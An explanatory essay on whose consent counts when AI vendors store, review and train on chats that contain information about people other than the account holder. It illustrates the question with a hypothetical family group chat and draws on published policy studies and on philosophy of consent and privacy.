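# Whose consent counts when an AI learns from conversations involving several people

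## The people in a conversation and how a model learns from it

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often bring other people into the conversation. They paste in a colleague's email, describe a partner's behaviour, or upload a recording in which someone else is talking. The companies that run the chatbots store these conversations and train later models on many of them. They get permission only from the person who opened the account and accepted the terms. Whether that person's agreement can also cover the others is a question for philosophy, law, research ethics and computer science. Much of the thinking on it comes from older settings such as group photographs, recorded telephone calls and family medical histories.

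### Six people and one set of terms

Suppose Alice copies a week of messages from her family's group chat into a chatbot and asks how to calm an argument. Ben and Carla wrote most of the messages. In one, Carla mentions that doctors have found a hereditary illness in Dev, who is not in the group. Dev has a sister, Esha, whom nobody mentions. Alice also uploads a voice note from the chat, in which Ben is speaking and a neighbour can be heard in the background, talking on her balcony. Alice likes the chatbot's advice and clicks the thumbs-up button. Only Alice has accepted any terms with the vendor. Here, "vendor" means the company that runs the chatbot, together with its contractors and suppliers.

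Alice has handed over a multi-party record, which is a chat log, recording, photo or other item that holds information about more than one person. The people in it are in five different positions.

| Role | Who | How the person came into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Alice | She uses the AI system, accepted its terms and brought the chat to it |
| Participant | Ben, Carla | They wrote or spoke part of the conversation but did not bring it to the AI system |
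| Person discussed | Dev | The conversation is about him, and he took no part in it |
| Bystander | The neighbour | A microphone caught her voice by accident |
| Person inferred about | Esha | Nobody mentions her, but the record lets others work something out about her |

Everyone in the table except Alice is a third party, but their positions differ in ways that matter for consent. Ben and Carla chose their words, though for an audience of relatives. Dev may not know that Carla told anyone. The neighbour had no reason to think a phone was recording. Esha's case is the oddest because the record never names her but may still reveal a health risk. If one copy of a faulty gene causes the illness, and Dev inherited that copy from a parent, a full sister has an even chance of carrying it too.

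### What happens when the chatbot answers

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token) in a text. To answer Alice, the vendor's computers feed the pasted chat and her question into the model, pick a likely next token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. This process doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the family chat when the next customer uses it.

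Answering can still expose people. Even without any training on this family, a chatbot that has just processed Carla's message may tell Alice that Dev's sister should consider a genetic test. Only Alice receives that inference at this step, but the later steps widen the audience.

### Storage and human review

After the model answers, the vendor stores the conversation. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents (privacy policies, linked sub-policies and help pages) from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the documents date from May 2025. By their reading, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

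Four of the six also offered a memory feature, which stores facts from earlier chats and adds them to the input of later ones. Carla's news could therefore reappear in Alice's later chats, again with no change to the weights.

People may read what the vendor stores. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood on 23 February 2026, and found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. Google tells Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". It disconnects a chat from the user's account before review, then keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

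Disconnecting the chat from the account protects Alice far better than it protects her relatives, whose names are in the text. Google and Anthropic also run filters to remove identifying details, but as Christakis points out, names, unusual facts and the story itself can remain. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

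### Training on the text

The vendor may then add the stored chat to the training data for a future model. In the basic form of training, software goes through the text one token at a time, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text says "Dev has" followed by the name of his illness, and the model gave that name a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1, it would be about 2.3. The software then adjusts all the model's weights very slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty.

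One family's chat is a tiny fraction of the training material, and most of what the model learns from it is general, such as how relatives argue or how people break bad news. Vendors train in periodic runs, as Christakis explains, so a stranger who opens the chatbot an hour after Alice cannot receive anything the model learned from her. With this kind of training, withdrawing consent works poorly, because a vendor that deletes a stored chat still cannot reliably remove its influence from a model it has already trained.

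The vendor quite likely trains on Alice's chat if she uses an ordinary consumer account and leaves the settings alone. King and colleagues conclude that all six developers train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, which their comparison table marks "Not Specified". Amazon's privacy policies did not mention such training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. For the companies that both studies cover, the default had not become more protective by early 2026.

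| Company | Training on consumer chats in King and colleagues | Position in February 2026 in Christakis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On by default from September 2025; opt-in before that | On by default, with an opt-out |
| Google | On by default | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| OpenAI | On by default, with an opt-out | On by default; opting out does not cost the user their chat history |
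| Microsoft | On by default, with an opt-out | Outside the sample |
| Meta | On by default; no clear opt-out | Outside the sample |
| Amazon | Policies silent; interface notice allows it | Outside the sample |
| xAI (Grok) | Outside the sample | On by default, with an opt-out |
| DeepSeek | Outside the sample | Policy allows it; default and opt-out path unclear |

Business accounts mostly have the opposite default, so if Alice had pasted the same messages into her employer's enterprise account, they would typically have stayed out of training. Ben and Carla's exposure therefore depends on which account Alice happened to use, and every opt-out in the table is a setting in her account.

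The details of the policies also matter for third parties, although the companies wrote them with users in mind. Of the six developers that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training, and it defined what it removes as "information that may identify you". OpenAI and Anthropic said more loosely that they may de-identify data, meaning that they may remove or replace details that show whom it concerns. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training and said that it tries to blur faces in images. Microsoft and Google both reserved the right to train on voice data, which could include the neighbour's voice. Meta said that it does not train on private messages sent through its apps, but this exclusion appears not to cover a private message from Carla that Alice pastes into Meta's chatbot,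 because the message would then be part of Alice's chat.

### What the thumbs-up adds

Alice's click gives the vendor a second kind of training material. The vendor keeps a preference log, which stores the model's answers with people's judgements of them, and trains the model on it to make it more likely to give answers people favour. A useful entry also needs the request, because nobody can tell whether advice about an argument is good without knowing what the argument was, so the family chat goes into the log with Alice's click.

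A common method has two stages. The vendor first trains a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts human judgements. Where the log holds pairs of answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 per cent. If the feedback is a single click, like Alice's, the vendor can instead train the reward model to predict approval or disapproval. In the second stage, the vendor adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

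Training on the raw text pushes a model to predict what Carla wrote, while training on the rating pushes it to answer the way it answered Alice. Training on the rating seems to affect third parties less, because the model mainly learns about tone and helpfulness. But if the approved answer repeated Dev's diagnosis, the training makes that wording more likely, along with the rest of the answer.

Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Under those rules, Alice may think she is rating only a paragraph of advice when she is also allowing the company to train on a week of her family's messages.

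### Transcripts for checking a released model

Vendors also use deployment transcripts, which are saved conversations from real use of a released model, to learn how the model behaves. Staff can read a transcript for signs of bad advice or abuse, or run Alice's request through a newer model and compare the two answers. Neither use changes any model's weights. But if the vendor uses the transcript to build a safety classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations, the classifier does learn from it.

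Opting out of training often leaves this route open. Christakis notes that most vendors reserve the right to use chats for safety whatever the user has chosen. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, for instance, the company may use it for safety research and to improve its safety models. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A threat in a family quarrel might well trigger a flag, and Ben could be the person who made it.

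### Memorisation

Models learn general patterns from training, but they occasionally memorise specific passages too. A model has memorised a passage if someone can get it to reproduce the passage, exactly or almost exactly, from a prompt that does not contain it. The risk is higher when a passage is repeated in the training data or has unusual, specific wording. Removing duplicates reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

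Christakis describes how A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale gave commercial models the beginnings of passages from novels and had them continue. The researchers recovered 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3.

A private chat is much harder to extract. The book experiments began from opening words that anyone can look up, and an outsider has no such starting point for Alice's family. Christakis adds that there appear to be few publicly documented leaks of identifiable private chats through this mechanism. He cites Google's tests of its Gemini 2 models, in which the company observed no personal information among the outputs it classed as memorised.

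When a record involves several people, however, some of them do have the opening words. Ben and Carla have the group chat on their phones, and in the record those messages are followed by Alice's private description of the quarrel. They could prompt the model with the chat to try to recover her description, though this would probably fail for a text that went through training once. The risk is small and hard to measure, and human review and long storage look like more immediate risks for this family.

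### How often other people appear in chat logs

The example matters more if people like Alice are common. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early study of what people disclose, analysed 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. A commercial detection tool found identifying details in more than 70 per cent of queries. That figure is easy to overinterpret, because the tool counted the names of organisations as well as people and could not tell real names from those of fictional characters, which are common in WildChat.

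The researchers found private emails and text messages that users had pasted in verbatim, a recommendation letter giving a student's score, and a user who wrote about their parents' divorce. They also had GPT-4 label the conversations that contained quoted emails and messages, which would have given a rough count of people in Ben and Carla's position. They dropped that label because its accuracy was below 70 per cent.

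Newer studies have better data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues persuaded 300 people to request their full ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Users revealed personal data in 35 per cent of conversations and 22 per cent of exchanges. Information about family or friends appeared in 12.8 per cent of exchanges. If all of those also count towards the 22 per cent, about 58 per cent of the exchanges with personal data include information about the user's family or friends.

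This is the closest thing to a count of third parties, but it is still a proxy. GPT-4o did the labelling, and 79 per cent of its personal-data labels were correct in a small sample that the researchers checked. The donors were all regular users with at least 100 conversations each. The category presumably includes harmless remarks such as "my brother is visiting", but it may not cover mentions of a boss or a client.

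Other recent work also suggests that users discuss other people with chatbots, but it doesn't give a more precise estimate of how often. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a model labelled 1,242,109 user messages and marked 34.5 per cent as containing personal information, but that figure includes what users revealed about themselves. *Whistledown* (2025) uses the term "teaspilling" for prompts in which users discuss colleagues, friends, partners or adversaries by name, often to get advice about a conflict. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected chat histories from donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Each donor confirmed that the account was their own, and a script in their browser removed names and email addresses before upload. The researchers acknowledge that donors also describe workplaces and other people, and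 that no automatic method removes such descriptions reliably.

### Research on people outside the account

Researchers studying AI assistants and groups have mostly looked at people other than Dev and Esha. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 on assistants that serve one user but come to involve more people. They extracted 118 cases of risk and recorded which additional people each case involved, for a total of 123 entries.

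In 100 of the 123 entries, people were involved directly, by sharing the assistant, speaking to it, or dealing with a user through it. In the other 23, they were involved indirectly and never operated the assistant. Fifteen of these entries covered people who were picked up by a microphone or camera, or reached by the assistant's output or actions. Only eight covered people who were involved through information someone else held, as Ben, Carla, Dev and Esha are. The neighbour doesn't fit neatly into either indirect group, because a phone recorded her before any assistant was involved.

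Chen and colleagues warn that their counts describe the literature, not how often anything happens in real use. One exchange in eight mentions family or friends, so eight entries out of 123 look more like a gap in the research than a sign that such cases are rare. Part of the gap comes from their selection criteria, which required an identifiable risk from an assistant in use and excluded work that dealt only with model training. Their eight entries therefore cover what an assistant does with a diagnosis like Dev's while helping someone like Alice, but not what happens when the vendor later trains on it.

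## Whether one person's consent can cover another

Moral philosophers treat consent as a power to release others from duties. A hairdresser normally has a duty not to cut a stranger's hair, and the stranger removes that duty by asking for a trim. When Alice accepted the vendor's terms, she released the vendor from some duties. It is less clear that she could release it from any duties it has to her relatives or the neighbour.

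### Consent cancels duties to the person who gives it

In *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, Healey (2018) bases his account of consent on directed duties, which are owed to a particular person. Someone who breaks a directed duty wrongs that person, who then has a special standing to complain. When X validly consents to something Y wants to do, X cancels Y's duty to X not to do it. The act may still be wrong for other reasons, but Y no longer wrongs X by doing it.

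In one of Healey's examples, X says that Y may eat her salad, but Y has already promised Z not to. If Y eats it anyway, he doesn't wrong X, but he wrongs Z, who never released him from the promise. Alice is in X's position, the vendor in Y's and Dev in Z's. Alice can release the vendor from duties it owes her, but not from any duty it may owe Dev not to keep or train on the news of his illness.

Parents are the main exception to the rule that one person can't consent for another. Manson (2018) explains in *The Scope of Consent* that a parent can permit a doctor to treat her own young child, but not someone else's. If Ben were Alice's six-year-old son, she might be able to agree on his behalf, but she can't do this for adult relatives. Dev could ask her to pass on his agreement, but the consent would still be his.

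In the salad example, Z has a claim because Y made a promise. Neither Alice nor the vendor promised Dev anything, so the example doesn't show that Dev has a claim. If he has no claim over what others do with the news of his diagnosis, he has nothing to waive, and the vendor needs only Alice's permission. Most of the philosophical dispute is therefore about whether people have claims over what others reveal about them and, if so, against whom.

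### Ties, similarities and differences

A privacy dependency exists when one person's privacy depends on what another person reveals. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) sort these dependencies by whether they arise from a social tie between the two people, a similarity or a difference. All three kinds can occur in the chats a vendor uses for training.

In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through that person's family, friends or associates. Alice's chat contains several such dependencies. Ram's review in *Jotwell* (2022) sets out the subtypes. In a "passthrough", one person passes on information about another, as Carla did with Dev's diagnosis. In a "bycatch", a device collects information about someone incidentally but foreseeably, as police body cameras do when they record passers-by and as Alice's voice note did with the neighbour. A tie can also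 identify someone. If Carla had written only "my cousin", a reader who knew her family might still have worked out that she meant Dev.

A similarity-based dependency can exist between strangers. Suppose thousands of users tell a chatbot that they are pregnant, and many of them also ask about tiredness and strong smells. A model trained on their chats could learn the association and guess that a later user who asks only about tiredness and smells is pregnant too. The earlier users revealed facts only about themselves.

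Difference-based dependencies reveal something about one person by contrast with others. Suppose the training set includes chats from four of the five people in an office, and each of the four says they did not report the manager. Anyone who can combine the chats knows that the fifth colleague did, even if that colleague has never used a chatbot. Barocas and Levy also include cases where a person stands out because many other people's data have shown what is normal, and cases where an observer becomes suspicious of the one person who refuses to disclose.

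Asking for consent works differently in each case. Alice could telephone Dev and ask. The earlier users could not have asked the pregnant woman, because nobody knew whom the model would later make guesses about. Even if the fifth colleague refused, the other four would still expose her. Ram adds that people who try to hide may stand out more, citing the US National Security Agency, which treated encryption itself as a reason to retain a message. For difference-based dependencies, Barocas and Levy conclude that limits on mass data collection would work better than individual choices.

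### Stated and inferred information

Barocas and Levy's definition covers anything that "others reveal". Munch and Mainz (2023), in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, think this is too broad because it includes two morally different acts. Carla stated a fact about Dev, whereas the four office workers each stated a fact about themselves, from which other people could infer something about a colleague. Munch and Mainz think it is obviously wrong to share someone else's protected information, but much less obvious that it is wrong to share information that is only about oneself.

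Some writers think that people can wrong others by sharing data about themselves. Munch and Mainz quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that "no individual has the moral authority to sell their data", because one person's data contain other people's. They state views of this kind as a precise thesis, that people have a duty not to share information about themselves if doing so lets the recipient infer something about another person that the other person has a right to keep private.

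Munch and Mainz object that this thesis would permit self-defence. If one identical twin wrongs the other by sending his own DNA profile to a doctor, he poses an unjustified threat, and under standard theories people may use necessary and proportionate harm to stop such threats. Munch and Mainz find it counterintuitive that even mild harm would be permissible in some of these cases. The objection depends on that intuition, and a defender of the thesis might accept that the second twin may, for example, delete the file before it reaches the doctor. Munch and Mainz also offer a different argument elsewhere that depends less on intuitions about force.

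### The argument from what people can know

Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* (2023) also opens with identical twins. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he has a predisposition to a heart disease, and posts the news on social media. His twin, Carl, is furious. Carl had taken a similar test years before and told nobody, because telling people would have exposed Peter. Peter replies that he may share whatever he likes about himself.

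Carl and Peter, who are identical twins, both appeal to the right to privacy but rely on different parts of it. Carl relies on excludability, a claim to keep other people from accessing one's personal information. Peter relies on waivability, a power to let people access one's own information by sharing it. These conflict because once Peter shares a fact about his genes, anyone who knows that identical twins have the same genes can infer the same fact about Carl.

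Munch and Mainz then ask whether excludability could in general extend to inferences, so that people would have a duty not to share facts about themselves from which others could infer private facts about someone else. They begin with a condition from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, which they call Transparency. Under this condition, a right can have a given scope only if people can in principle access the facts that determine their duties under it. Otherwise people who are trying to behave well will make errors they had little chance of avoiding. Some will unknowingly wrong someone and owe that person amends, while others will needlessly give up things they were free to do.

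1. A plausible account of a claim must not impose costs of error on duty-bearers that nobody could justify to them.
2. If excludability restricts sharing because of what others might infer, duty-bearers will make errors whose costs nobody could justify to them.
3. So this reading of excludability is implausible.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Munch and Mainz support it with the case of Miles, who is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and talks to a friend. Miles carefully avoids mentioning health, but the friend has recently read a lot of medical papers and works out a good deal about the brother's health from the description. If the brother's right covers such inferences, Miles has violated it, even though he couldn't have known what his friend would deduce. What listeners can infer depends on what they already know and how well they reason, which speakers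 can't observe.

This argument works well for conversations between friends, but less well for chatbots. A user who describes a brother's behaviour to a chatbot knows that the developer trained it on a great deal of medical text, and is often asking for the inference that Miles could not foresee. The user therefore cannot plead ignorance as Miles can, and needs another justification, such as wanting to help the brother.

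Munch and Mainz's second argument concerns what people waive when they share. Suppose a woman sends a friend a photograph of herself at the beach. The friend can infer an early cancer from her skin and a quarrel with her partner from her missing wedding ring. On a narrow reading of waivability, she permits the friend to see only what the photograph shows. On a broad reading, she also permits the friend to infer whatever can be inferred from it. Combining these readings with the two readings of excludability gives four views.

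| | Narrow waivability: sharing a fact waives claims over that fact only | Broad waivability: sharing a fact also waives claims over what others can infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow excludability:** sharing facts about oneself does not wrong people about whom others draw inferences | Acceptable distribution of costs | Unfair to right-holders, who give up claims they could not foresee losing |
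| **Broad excludability:** sharing facts about oneself can wrong those people | Unfair to duty-bearers, who answer for inferences they could not foresee | Unfair to both |

Broad excludability with narrow waivability would give people the most protection. Munch and Mainz reject it because the person who shares would be responsible for unforeseeable inferences about others, while the others would not have to accept unforeseeable inferences from what they shared about themselves. This part of the argument is weaker than the Miles case, because everyone sometimes shares and is sometimes the subject of inferences, so the burdens might roughly even out over a lifetime. Unforeseeable errors would still be a problem, though, and that is enough for their conclusion if the second premise holds.

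### Why genes and databases are different

Munch and Mainz allow that Peter might wrong Carl after all. Everyone knows that relatives share genes and knows that everyone else knows it, which philosophers call common knowledge. Peter therefore had access to the facts that would determine his duty, so he cannot use Transparency as an excuse. Munch and Mainz do not decide whether he wrongs Carl. They claim only that if privacy dependencies ever limit what people may share about themselves, they do so in rare cases like this one.

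Esha's case is one of the rare ones. Carla's message describes Dev's illness as hereditary, so any reader can see that it matters to his sister. The inference is weaker than in the twins' case, since Esha has at most an even chance of having inherited the gene, but it is just as easy to foresee. It would be harsh to conclude that Dev needed Esha's permission before telling relatives about his own diagnosis, because his illness gave him strong reasons to talk about it. Alice had weaker reasons, and the vendor has none of the reasons that Dev's illness gave him.

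A reviewer of the paper also objected that if nobody has duties about what others can infer, the owner of an anonymised database seems to have no duty to reduce the risk that outsiders will identify the people in it. Most people think the owner does have this duty. Munch and Mainz reply that Transparency excuses only those who have no reasonable way of finding out what their sharing will reveal. Database owners can find out, because professional standards describe the risks and earlier attacks are on record.

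The same reply applies to AI vendors, probably more strongly. A vendor can't predict every inference its model will draw about every Esha. But before release, it can test whether the model guesses diagnoses from descriptions of symptoms or links a relative's illness to the rest of the family. It also chooses the training data and the filters. A duty to look for foreseeable kinds of inference and reduce them would not expose the vendor to the sort of gamble Miles faced, so it can't rely on Munch and Mainz's defence of ordinary people.

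Munch and Mainz also consider users who knowingly give their data to technology companies to train models that predict sensitive facts about people. They have in mind research such as Wang and Kosinski's work predicting sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and Gebru and colleagues' work predicting political preferences from cars. They accept that contributing to such a model may be wrong, but they classify it as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, not as violating a right to privacy. On this view, a user's consent could settle what she permits about herself without settling whether she should help build the model.

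If vendors clearly told users what they would infer about other people, that knowledge might give users duties. Munch and Mainz accept this in principle but think current practice is extremely far from it. They suggest focusing instead on the companies that exploit privacy dependencies, or on collective duties that a state would enforce by regulation. Barocas and Levy reach a similar view for a different reason. They argue that people can barely make good decisions about their own privacy, so it makes little sense to "further burden our individual choices" with everyone else's.

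### Dev's claim over a fact that Carla stated

None of this protects Carla. She wrote that Dev had the illness, so nobody had to infer it. She knew what she was revealing, about whom, and to which relatives. Munch and Mainz list sharing private information with third parties as a common example of a privacy violation, and they think people usually understand such situations well enough to avoid mistakes. Alice also knew what the messages contained when she pasted them, assuming she had read them. Transparency therefore does not rule out a claim by Dev against either of them.

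A person may have no right to stop others from discussing him. In a 1975 article that many later writers treat as a starting point, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined acquaintances who gossip about someone's personal life. They violated no right in getting their information and break no confidence by passing it on. In the passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, she concludes that their gossip violates no right, because nobody has a right to be spared other people's gossip. In its teaching notes, the college asks why she did not derive such a right from a right not to be caused distress.

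On Thomson's view, Dev's claim depends on how Carla found out. If he told her in confidence, or she read a letter from his hospital without permission, she may have violated a right of his. If his mother announced it at lunch, Carla probably hasn't. Alice may not know how Carla found out, and the vendor almost certainly can't tell from the messages. Other philosophers would give Dev a claim even against ordinary gossip. Some think he shares ownership of the information. Others hold a view called contextual integrity, on which the vendor's use is wrong because it breaks the norms of the family setting the information came from.

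Carla could reasonably have taken Dev's open announcement at lunch as a sign that he didn't mind his cousins knowing about his diagnosis. A vendor reading the same message has no such sign that he would accept it knowing, and people generally prefer strangers not to have their medical details. If the vendor has a duty to be careful with information that its subject would probably want to keep private, that duty clearly covers Dev's diagnosis.

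### What people keep after making something public

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) defend a duty of roughly this kind. They start from a dispute over Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland. Radar scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up, without telling the people who had written the tweets. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It suspended the app after an angry reaction and closed it permanently nine days after the launch.

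Thomson's theory seems to support the charity. She held that people who leave a picture, even by accident, where others can hardly avoid seeing it waive their right to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson think that the same reasoning would cover anything a viewer could infer from the picture. They reject this reasoning because a person waives a right intentionally. An accident can make some duties impossible to fulfil, but the others remain. For example, a visitor who can't help seeing the picture still has a duty not to describe it to everyone else.

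Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. She publishes her DNA under her own name to encourage research, without realising that an expert could use it to diagnose her. Brian, a researcher, makes the diagnosis and takes it to the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Annabel waived her right over the DNA sequence but not over the diagnosis, so Brian violates her privacy. If he had announced her eye colour, he would have done nothing wrong, because he would have had no reason to think she wanted to hide it.

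Rumbold and Wilson argue that people who draw inferences about others should not obtain or pass on information if they have reason to think it was once private and its subject would want to keep it private. They therefore accept using tweets to detect flu, since people who tweet about their colds seem relaxed about sharing this, but not to detect suicidal thoughts.

Rumbold and Wilson's view is compatible with Munch and Mainz's. Both pairs hold that sharing a fact does not waive claims over what others can infer from it. Munch and Mainz defend the person who shares but leave open whether anyone has a right against the person who infers, while Rumbold and Wilson defend such a right. Someone could accept both positions and conclude that the earlier chatbot users did nothing wrong by discussing their pregnancies, but that the vendor does wrong if it uses what the model learned to expose another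 woman's pregnancy. Mainz, writing alone, argues instead that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. His principle wouldn't settle Dev's case, because part of the dispute is whether the vendor obtained Carla's message legitimately.

Rumbold and Wilson give another example much like the neighbour on the balcony. A couple are having a personal argument so loudly that the people next door can't avoid hearing it, but those people still have a duty not to listen carefully or repeat what they hear. Alice's phone recorded her neighbour in much the same way. If the vendor's software transcribes the background speech along with Ben's, it comes close to listening carefully, and training on the transcript would be a further use that the neighbour did nothing to invite.

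This theory does not settle whether training violates privacy, because Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether analysing data in bulk, without trying to identify anyone, does so at all. A vendor could argue that it is learning how families quarrel and has no interest in Dev. That argument is reasonable for most of the patterns a model learns, but it does not cover a reviewer who reads the chat or a model that repeats the diagnosis.

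### Alice's right to tell her own story

Alice can say in her defence that the quarrel happened to her. She can't explain why she is upset without describing what Ben and Carla wrote, and many other facts about her life are also facts about someone else. If she needed everyone's consent before describing them, any one person could stop her from asking for help. The people most likely to refuse would often be those she needed help with, such as a violent partner.

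Philosophers on both sides of the privacy debate accept much of this. Munch and Mainz call it common sense that the right to privacy includes a right to share information about oneself. Thomson went further in favour of speech. According to notes from Pomona College, she held that press freedom outweighs a right not to be caused distress, so people have no real privacy right against publication in the press. If newspapers have that freedom, it would be odd to deny Alice a conversation about her own family.

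Rumbold and Wilson would reach a similar result for Alice without denying that the others have claims. They distinguish infringing a right from violating it, which means infringing it without sufficient justification. In one of their examples, someone works out from hints at a family meal that their sister has lost her job. Telling the rest of the family infringes her privacy, but may be justified if the family can then support her. Alice might likewise infringe a claim of Ben's by showing his messages to a chatbot, but be justified because she is trying to end the argument.

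This kind of justification covers only what Alice needs to share. It is strong for Ben and Carla's side of the quarrel, because the advice would be useless without it. It is much weaker for Dev's diagnosis, unless the argument was about that, and it hardly covers the neighbour. An appeal to self-expression also supports Dev, not just Alice. Rumbold and Wilson, following the philosopher Andrei Marmor, base privacy on an interest in having reasonable control over how one presents oneself to different people. Alice's interest in describing her life is very similar to Dev's interest in deciding who learns of his illness.

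### Whether permission for advice covers training

Even if Alice may seek advice about her relatives, the vendor needs a separate justification for training on what she writes. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of someone who goes on holiday and leaves a neighbour the house key so that he can water the garden. The key also gives him access to the swimming pool. If he swims against the owner's wishes, he violates the owner's property right, even though the owner made it possible. Similarly, a vendor that answers Alice's question necessarily has the text it would need for training, but this does not give it permission to train on that text.

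Whether a particular consent covers a particular use is harder to say, because people always consent without knowing everything. In Manson's example, a patient agrees to a blood test, and her consent covers the test even though she doesn't know that the syringe came from Scotland. He also considers biobanks, which store tissue samples and data for future research. A donor can consent to research in general, even though nobody can yet describe the specific projects. But this broad consent has limits, and doesn't permit the biobank to sell her data or give it to insurers.

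Manson shows that a person's intentions can't settle the scope of their consent on their own, since nobody has every detail of an action in mind. Dougherty (2021), in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, argues that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else acts, and that its scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Dougherty's account is useful here because Alice and her relatives have done quite different things, which provide different evidence.

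Alice accepted terms that allow training, which is some evidence that she permits it, though weaker evidence if she never saw the setting. Christakis found that OpenAI and xAI treat a thumbs-up as enough to train on the whole conversation, even when the user has opted out. That click is weaker evidence still, because it most naturally expresses an opinion about an answer. A company could point to its written policy, but the user's opt-out is clear evidence that they don't permit training.

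Ben and Carla never accepted the vendor's terms. By posting in a family chat, they let their relatives read the messages and perhaps ask an outsider for advice, which could reasonably include a chatbot. Training on the messages is a different act, done by the vendor for a purpose unrelated to the quarrel. A defender of training might say that it hardly matters to Ben and Carla because one chat barely changes a model, which may be true of the model's general abilities. The argument is less convincing if training also means longer storage and a chance that a stranger will read the messages, because people care about both when they decide what to write to their families. If Ben wouldn't mind and Carla would, the vendor also needs a rule for combining their answers.

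Dev, Esha and the neighbour did nothing that anyone could interpret as consent to training, however generously we read what Alice, Ben and Carla agreed to. A vendor that wants to train on Dev's diagnosis must get his agreement, show that the training infringes no claim of his, or justify the infringement. The justification would have to come from the value of the training, because Alice already had her advice before it began.

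## Who has a say over shared information

Once Carla had posted her message, everyone in the group chat knew about Dev's illness. Theories of privacy differ on who may decide whether the news is shared further. Under some, the people who know it control it jointly. Under others, the decision depends on the norms of family life. Under still others, a democratic body decides, because what a vendor does with thousands of such chats affects people who appear in none of them.

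### Confidants as co-owners

Communication privacy management is a theory of how people decide what to reveal and what they expect from those they tell. Petronio, Child and Hall set it out in eight axioms in *Communication Privacy Management Theory*. People believe they own their private information and have a right to control it. When they tell someone, the listener becomes an authorised co-owner, and the original owner expects the listener to look after the information as a trustee would. Control then depends on rules the co-owners negotiate about who else may know, how much, and who may pass the information on. When these rules break down or people misunderstand them, which Petronio and her co-authors call "turbulence", the co-owners have to renegotiate.

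Suppose Dev confided only in Carla. He is the original owner of the information and she is a co-owner. If he asked her to tell nobody, she broke an explicit rule when she messaged the group. If he didn't ask for anything, she had to guess, and Petronio and colleagues warn that people's assumptions about unspoken rules can be wrong. Either way, Dev would still see the information as his, but he would have lost much of his practical control over it. He could complain to Carla and ask Ben and Alice to keep quiet, but he couldn't negotiate with a vendor without knowing it had the message.

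The theory doesn't determine whose wishes should win when co-owners disagree. In one of the chapter's examples, Jamie learns that they have gonorrhoea and confronts Quinn, their only sexual partner. Quinn tells other people, who mock Jamie on Twitter, and then argues that the diagnosis concerns Quinn's health too. The twin Peter made a similar argument for posting his genetic test. Petronio and colleagues treat Jamie and Quinn as co-owners who should have agreed on rules.

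The axioms also describe what people believe about ownership, which doesn't establish that they own anything. A follower of Thomson could accept all eight axioms and still deny that Dev has a right against gossip. The theory is better used as evidence of what people expect when they confide in someone, and those expectations help show what Dev permitted.

### Whether a vendor can be a co-owner

Petronio and colleagues apply their theory to organisations as well as to friends and families, so a company could in principle be a co-owner. A hospital plausibly qualifies, because the patient chooses to tell it something, expects it to act as a trustee, and can to some extent agree with its staff on who else may know.

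The vendor meets none of these conditions for Dev's diagnosis. Dev did not give it access, and it has no way to learn his rules. Alice accepted standard terms that she couldn't negotiate. The vendor comes closer to meeting the conditions for facts about Alice herself, since she chose to disclose them and her training setting is a crude rule. But calling the vendor a co-owner of Dev's diagnosis would give it a say in where the information goes next, even though nobody with authority over that information gave it access.

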